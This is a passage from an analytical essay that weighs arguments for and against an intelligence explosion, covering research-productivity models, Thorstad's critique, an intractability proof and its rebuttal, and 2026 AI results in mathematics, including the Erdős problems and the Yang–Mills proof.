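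Assuming *λ* is 1, Bloom and his colleagues estimated *β* at about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. The chip figure follows from the fact that transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the effort available, growth would have accelerated sharply.

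The chip industry is a poor example for a critic who argues that falling research productivity prevents an intelligence explosion. Its research productivity fell a great deal, but its technology improved far more. The figure for the whole economy suggests the opposite conclusion, and nobody knows in advance whether designing intelligent machines will be more like designing chips or like research in the wider economy.

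### Gains that shrink

Walsh makes a simpler case for diminishing returns. If each generation of a self-improving machine gains half as much intelligence as the one before, a machine that starts at 100 and first gains 50 will then gain 25, 12.5 and so on. It can improve forever without doubling its original intelligence. Yampolskiy, who disagrees with Walsh about much else, also wrote that diminishing returns set in quickly once a machine has made the easy discoveries.

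Walsh's sum is correct, but the result depends on his choice of one half. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the exact conditions for this kind of growth to reach infinity in a finite time. The lengths of the generations must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any limit. Shrinking gains can still meet the second condition, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. To show that a machine's intelligence has a ceiling, a critic needs to know how fast the gains shrink, and Walsh cites no measurement of this.

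Kurzweil also predicts less than infinite growth. If each generation took a year, intelligence could not become infinite by any date, but it could still grow a millionfold by 2045.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that gains in machine intelligence would reach a ceiling if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rose with the square of how intelligent it is. Under that assumption, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design a machine only 19% more intelligent than itself, and all the improvements after the first machine would add up to one more doubling.

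In his calculation, each improvement depends on how much more intelligent the designer is than the previous one, so a designer who is no more intelligent than the last makes no progress. But human engineers have improved computers for eighty years without becoming noticeably more intelligent. They did so by spending more time and building on earlier work, which a machine could also do.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

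In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence will not keep accelerating. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it.

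Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He accepts that machines may be much better than people at handling large amounts of knowledge, so the burden of knowledge that Jones described might not slow them much. But he concludes that good ideas would still get harder to find, whoever did the research.

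Bottlenecks are another reason discovery might not keep accelerating. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, which include physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, that faster thinking does not shorten. Energy, money and the size of atoms also limit how far engineers can shrink transistors.

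Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

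The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because it depends on how playing strength is measured. The usual measure is Elo points. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Progress that is linear in Elo points is therefore exponential in the ratio of expected scores, which is also a reasonable measure. Walsh similarly remarked that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale.

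Thorstad also examines two philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always produces at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when there were still plenty of easy discoveries to make.

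Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), says that a system's speed of improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In one version of his model, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He justifies this by supposing that computers doubled in power every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But effort rose 18-fold, so this assumption is wrong, as Thorstad points out. In a version considered in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), recalcitrance and design effort both rise in proportion to intelligence and cancel out, so intelligence grows by the same amount every year and never explodes. The paper acknowledges that this argument is not decisive, because nobody has shown that recalcitrance behaves that way.

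### Replies to Thorstad

Readers commenting on Harris's *summary against the singularity hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, raised several objections. One was that the bottlenecks are not independent. Researchers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more, and those who are stuck on algorithms can build larger models. This is a reasonable point about inputs that can replace one another, but it applies less to factories and power stations.

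Another reader cited the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who showed that standard economic models predict accelerating growth once AI can replace most human workers and the profits can pay for more AI. These models already assume that ideas get harder to find. Growth also accelerates in the equation above whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. A defender of the paper replied that it had never claimed diminishing returns were decisive, only that they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that supporters of the hypothesis still had to provide a strong argument for it.

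Thorstad is right about who has to provide the evidence, at least for a claim as strong as Bostrom's. His paper also includes a good warning against extending curves. A well-known 1960 model of accelerating population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, and the actual number is a little over eight billion. But his fishing argument shows only that *β* is above zero, not that it is larger than *λ*, and the equation predicts an explosion or a slowdown depending on which is larger.

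His point about computing power and intelligence could make up the difference. For chip density, the feedback fails only if each doubling gives machines less than about 14% more research ability. If every doubling added the same fixed amount of ability, the gain would fall below 14% after about seven doublings, since one part in eight is 12.5%. But twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of the same program, so research effort can keep growing even if no single machine becomes much more intelligent, as long as the copies can find different things to work on.

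### Estimates for AI research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the balance for AI software. They considered how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research doubles. This number, which they call *r*, corresponds to *λ* divided by *β*, so software progress would accelerate with fully automated research if *r* is above 1. They concluded from past improvements in AI algorithms that *r* could well be above 1.

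In a second paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate for *r* of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *λ* equals 1, an *r* of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last. At 0.4 each doubling takes 2.8 times as long, and at 3.6 about 61% as long. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

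These probabilities depend heavily on judgement. The data on past progress are sparse, and companies bought more computers while hiring more researchers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Eth and Davidson name two possible bottlenecks: the time it takes to train a new model and the limited number of chips available for experiments. If experiments limit progress more than a shortage of ideas does, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

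*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) adds to the model the tasks that only people can do. Technical progress increases research capacity by increasing effective computing power and by reducing the share of research tasks that still need a person. The slower of these effects determines how fast research capacity grows in the long run. If a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises research capacity by *m*%, growth accelerates indefinitely only when *λ* × *m* is larger than *β*.

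This is more demanding than the simple version, which assumes *m* is 1. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the simple version predicts an explosion. But growth slows if each 1% improvement raises research capacity by only 0.4% because people still have to do tasks that machines are slow to take over. Very cheap machine labour would not change this. The paper also distinguishes a lasting acceleration from a temporary one, and a few years of faster progress in the data could be either.

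Evidence from inside the companies is limited so far. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress that it could attribute to AI, though outsiders cannot easily check this. The finding counts against a rapid explosion having already been under way at a leading laboratory. It is weak evidence about what would happen if machines did all of the research, because an *r* slightly above 1 would produce little visible acceleration while people still did much of the work.

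### How much slower

A cost limit has better support than most of the other limits that critics have proposed. Bloom and his colleagues measured a decline in research productivity in several industries, and Allen, Jones and Thorstad offer plausible explanations for it. The depletion of easy discoveries would affect machines as well as people. But the same measurements give critics little reason to expect progress to stop. In the equation, growth slows when *β* is larger than *λ*, but technology never stops improving. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, for example, it eventually rises with the square of time. A critic who expects a halt would also need to show, for example, that the remaining gains add up to a small total.

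Even a slowdown could refute Kurzweil's dates. His calculation for 2045 assumes that the computing a thousand dollars buys will grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months, compared with one every sixteen months in his own figures for 2005 to 2023. At the slower rate, thirty doublings would take forty years, which would move the last stage of his calculation to the early 2070s. Even sustaining that rate would probably require more research effort every year.

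## Whether limits on human understanding also limit machines

Several critics above assume that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Allen and Greaves thought programmers would have to wait for a science of cognition, and Kurzweil himself planned to learn the brain's principles by reverse engineering it. If the assumption is false, a limit on what people can understand would not stop them from making intelligent machines, although the machines might have the same limit.

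### Building without understanding

Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a designer who understands it. Natural selection produced the human brain by preserving variations that helped animals leave descendants, which required no understanding of how brains work. But the process took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, so it does not show that engineers could produce intelligence in a similar way with the time and resources available to them.

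Engineers can do this much faster by training a neural network.

1. Engineers set up a long formula, the network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers. At first the numbers are random.
2. A program feeds the network a piece of text and hides the next word. The network outputs a probability for every word that might come next.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next. The lower the probability of that word, the larger the error.
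4. Using calculus, the program works out whether raising each adjustable number slightly would increase or reduce the error, and by how much. It then moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the error.
5. The program repeats this with more text, often trillions of words of it.

A formula with one adjustable number shows how the fourth step works. Suppose the formula is *y* = *w* × *x*, and in the only example *x* is 2 and *y* should be 6. If *w* starts at 1, the formula gives 2, which is too low, so the program raises *w*. With a suitable step size, *w* moves to 1.8, then 2.28, then about 2.57, and keeps getting closer to 3, although nobody typed in that value.

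With more adjustable numbers, training can find a whole method that nobody wrote. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned, only from examples of sums, to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 112 plus 3 makes 2. The network converted each number into angles, combined the angles using trigonometry, and read the sum off the result. The researchers could understand the method once they had found it, but nobody has explained more than small parts of the far larger networks in commercial systems.

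Companies then train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. This training strengthens whatever the models did in their successful attempts, so at this stage the models do more than imitate text that people wrote.

Engineers still need to know what kinds of network train well, much of which they learned by trial and error, and they need a way to measure success. Neither amounts to knowing the principles of intelligence, which is the knowledge that critics said was missing. But because engineers don't know how a finished network works, they cannot reliably predict when it will fail.

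### A proof that training would take too long

Training an AI system is a search, and some searches take too long to be practical. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that any attempt to create human-like cognition by learning from data would take too long. They conclude that the AI systems people can build in the near future are at best "decoys" for human minds.

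Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. They give her better conditions than any real engineer has, so that if she cannot succeed, nobody can. She can draw examples of human behaviour whenever she likes, each one pairing a situation *s* with something a person did in it. From these she must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition in new situations:

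probability of acceptable behaviour ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set that would be acceptably human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. A program that chooses at random succeeds at the rate |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, which is 5% if 50 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable. To qualify, a program has to beat this rate by only *ε*(*n*), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia's method also has to work only some of the time.

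Van Rooij and her colleagues prove that even this is intractable by relating it to a problem that computer scientists already knew to be intractable. In that problem, someone can draw strings of bits, each labelled yes or no. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to work out which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning, she could apply it to the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, she would know that the labels were predictable. If repeated attempts never beat chance, she could conclude that the labels were not predictable. Her method would therefore quickly solve a problem that nobody can solve quickly, so it cannot exist.

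Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the two halves of this argument are about different data. In the intractable problem, the labels can follow any pattern that a program can generate quickly. They might come from a secret code, which nobody could learn from examples. So the proof rules out a method that learns from all such data, but Dr Ingenia needs only one that learns from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

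Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out things machines can already do. If we replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, the mathematics stays the same and implies that nobody can train a network to classify them, which researchers did in 2012. The argument would even imply that a machine cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He compares the mistake to claiming that a particular Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem must be hard because SAT is hard in general.

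A defender of the theorem could reply that human behaviour does include every kind of pattern, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, even one that encrypts a message. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the person's written steps, the pattern may become easy to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and the encryption key, nobody could predict the result, but predicting it isn't part of what we mean by human-like intelligence.

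Supporters of the theorem have since stressed that people can handle an unlimited range of situations. That is true, but such a range can still have a simple pattern. For example, children learn one short procedure that works for all of the infinitely many possible sums.

The type of network also affects how fast a machine learns. Image-recognition networks have a structure that suits natural pictures, so they learn much faster than a blind search would. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a theorem that van Rooij presented in a talk holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network. Children probably also start with helpful assumptions, as Chomsky argued about grammar, since they learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

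Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, but he acknowledges that nobody has proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still contain something that no practical method of training can capture. If so, a machine might never pass a sufficiently demanding Turing test, and Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 would fail. His forecast for 2045 depends more on what machines can do than on how closely they resemble people, so a "decoy" that designed better computers would be enough.

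### Finding an answer, checking it and understanding it

If people can build machines they don't understand, those machines might also discover things people don't understand. The implications depend on the difference between finding an answer, checking it and understanding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone can check in a minute that 83 and 97 work, but the check doesn't show how to find them. Similarly, a student can confirm every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true or how to prove a similar one.

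Mathematicians had to consider these differences long before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, too many to check comfortably by hand. Some mathematicians complained that the proof showed them the theorem was true but not why.

AlphaFold 2 also finds answers without explaining them. It takes the sequence of a protein, along with similar sequences from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together across species are often close together in the folded protein, and the network learned to use clues like this. It predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable the prediction is, but it does not describe the series of movements through which a real protein reaches its shape.

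This has practical drawbacks. AlphaFold 2 often predicts only one shape for a protein that switches between two, and it does not reliably predict how a single mutation will affect a protein. But a chemist designing a drug can use a correct structure without knowing how the protein folded. Laboratories can also measure protein structures, so the predictions are not beyond human knowledge. Measuring a structure can take months or years, however, and AlphaFold 2 made such knowledge much easier to obtain.

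### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a better place to test whether machines can go beyond what people know, because checking a proof requires no laboratory. But someone still has to check that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue of problems, had missed.

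Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a more careful test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Five AI models made one attempt at each, without internet access and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. They had to produce a complete proof or disproof in the proof-checking language Lean.

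GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. These attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra's success also varied between attempts. It solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt in three.

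These scores probably understate how often Astra can find a proof, because writing one in Lean can be a huge task in itself. When OpenAI's earlier model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, its argument took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the 18-page paper could cite.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. Bergal estimated that mathematical conjectures are solved at a rate of about 0.6% a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the 68 would be solved in two months was about 7%. She studied a different sample, and Epoch's count includes any problems that people solved without AI, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The new pace might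 not last, since one company published so many of the solutions at once.

### The October manuscripts

That release, announced on 6 October in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI said an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claimed to have solved 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%.

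OpenAI published results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company selected the results it considered significant, so this figure is not quite a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

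About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with Lean proofs. A computer has checked the reasoning in these proofs, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the original problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "above 2" when formalising it, a machine could immediately disprove the statement, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unresolved. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original ones.

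The results without Lean proofs depend on human readers to check them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 others.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts on number theory. He thought only seven were notable, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but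 some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Independent mathematicians have therefore confirmed only a small part of the October release, and it would be a mistake to count all 372 results as new knowledge. But the case that machines can go beyond existing human knowledge doesn't depend on the total. Epoch ran its own test on problems it had chosen before any solution was known, and a separate program checked Astra's proofs. *Erdos90*, by the GitHub user plby, gives a formal Lean proof of the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in a repository separate from OpenAI's.

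### Proofs that nobody understands

Many experts have struggled to read the October manuscripts. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's paper on it the night it appeared. Aaronson, her husband, quotes her complaint that much of it was unclear and that it mentioned earlier work without explaining how it helped. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his own favourite problems. He said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

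This looks like a small version of Kurzweil's Singularity in a single field, with results arriving faster than unaided people can follow them, though the papers may be hard to read just because they are badly written. A proof that skips steps and uses undefined terms is difficult for any reader, even if the idea behind it is simple. To show that a proof is beyond human understanding, someone would have to explain why experts could not understand even a well-written version of it. A few weeks of confusion shows only that people have not understood the proofs so far.

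The first of these results, the counterexample from May, suggests that people can catch up. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it had already inspired further work in both fields by the time the company announced ten more results that summer. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but mathematicians can hardly build on an idea without understanding some of it.

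The clearest case so far of checking without understanding concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a mass gap, which would mean it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The model had also written a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand".

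OpenAI chose the committee, and the long proof was still unpublished when Mint reported the decision. But the committee published the Lean code, so others can check it. If the code holds up, we know the first part of the problem has been solved, though perhaps nobody yet knows why the proof works.

The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks the machine's proof was within human ability, although people had not found it. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is still far off, because a machine would have no comparable earlier work to build on.

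### Where checking is slow or impossible

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can never go beyond what people already know. But answers in mathematics can be checked more quickly and reliably than answers in other fields, which makes it easier to train a system and to trust it afterwards.

In medicine, for example, a machine might propose a treatment for ageing in a few seconds, but doctors would need decades to learn whether it lengthened people's lives. Faster reasoning could lead to better treatments and so fewer failed trials, but each trial would still have to last long enough for the patients to age.

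There is no agreed test for theories of consciousness. Suppose a machine produced a theory of how brains produce experience, and the theory correctly predicted everything people say about their feelings. A rival theory might make the same predictions but differ on whether a particular machine feels pain. The mathematical results therefore do not weaken McGinn's claim that the human mind is closed to the right theory.

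The results also do nothing to weaken universal limits. Turing's theorem, for example, holds however many individual problems machines solve.

Kurzweil's forecast depends most on research into computers and AI, where results are easier to check than in medicine but harder than in mathematics. An engineer can test a new algorithm by running it, often within hours. A new method for training large models may take months to test, and a new way to manufacture chips may take years. Machines may therefore advance quickly in some parts of this research and have to wait for results in others.

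### Concepts that machines inherit from people

A critic who accepts all the mathematical results can still argue that a machine trained on human writing inherits human concepts. It may combine them in ways that nobody has tried, as people do, but it may be unable to form a concept that no human could have. If McGinn is right that no one can form the concept that explains consciousness, nobody has written about that concept, so no language model has been trained on text about it.

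The results of 2026 provide some support for this. The Yang–Mills proof extends Balaban's work. Scientific American reported that experts who studied the ten results OpenAI announced in August found that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies.

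Borrowing human ideas does not by itself show that machines are limited to those ideas, because people borrow ideas too. Newton learned geometry and algebra from books before he invented calculus. A critic who claims this limit has to explain why a machine that starts with human concepts could not form others.

There is some evidence that machines can learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, given only the rules of Go, learned by playing against itself and beat an earlier version that had defeated one of the world's best players. AlphaFold 2 learned mostly from measurements of proteins, not from what biologists had written about them. Both networks must represent useful patterns internally, and these need not all correspond to human concepts. But Go has fixed rules and AlphaFold 2 predicts a quantity that people had already defined, so neither is an example of a machine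 inventing a new scientific theory.

The mathematical results can't settle the matter either. Mathematicians could state these problems in existing terms, which is why someone could write them in Lean. Infobae reports that some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them itself. Even these questions used familiar concepts. A proof may introduce new concepts, but it will be hard to tell whether any of the long proofs did until people understand them.

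Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test. Engineers would train a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The system would have to replace the idea of gravity as a force with the idea of curved space and time. Success would be good evidence that a machine can go beyond the concepts in its training data. McGinn could still reply that general relativity is a theory a human mind can form, since Einstein formed it.
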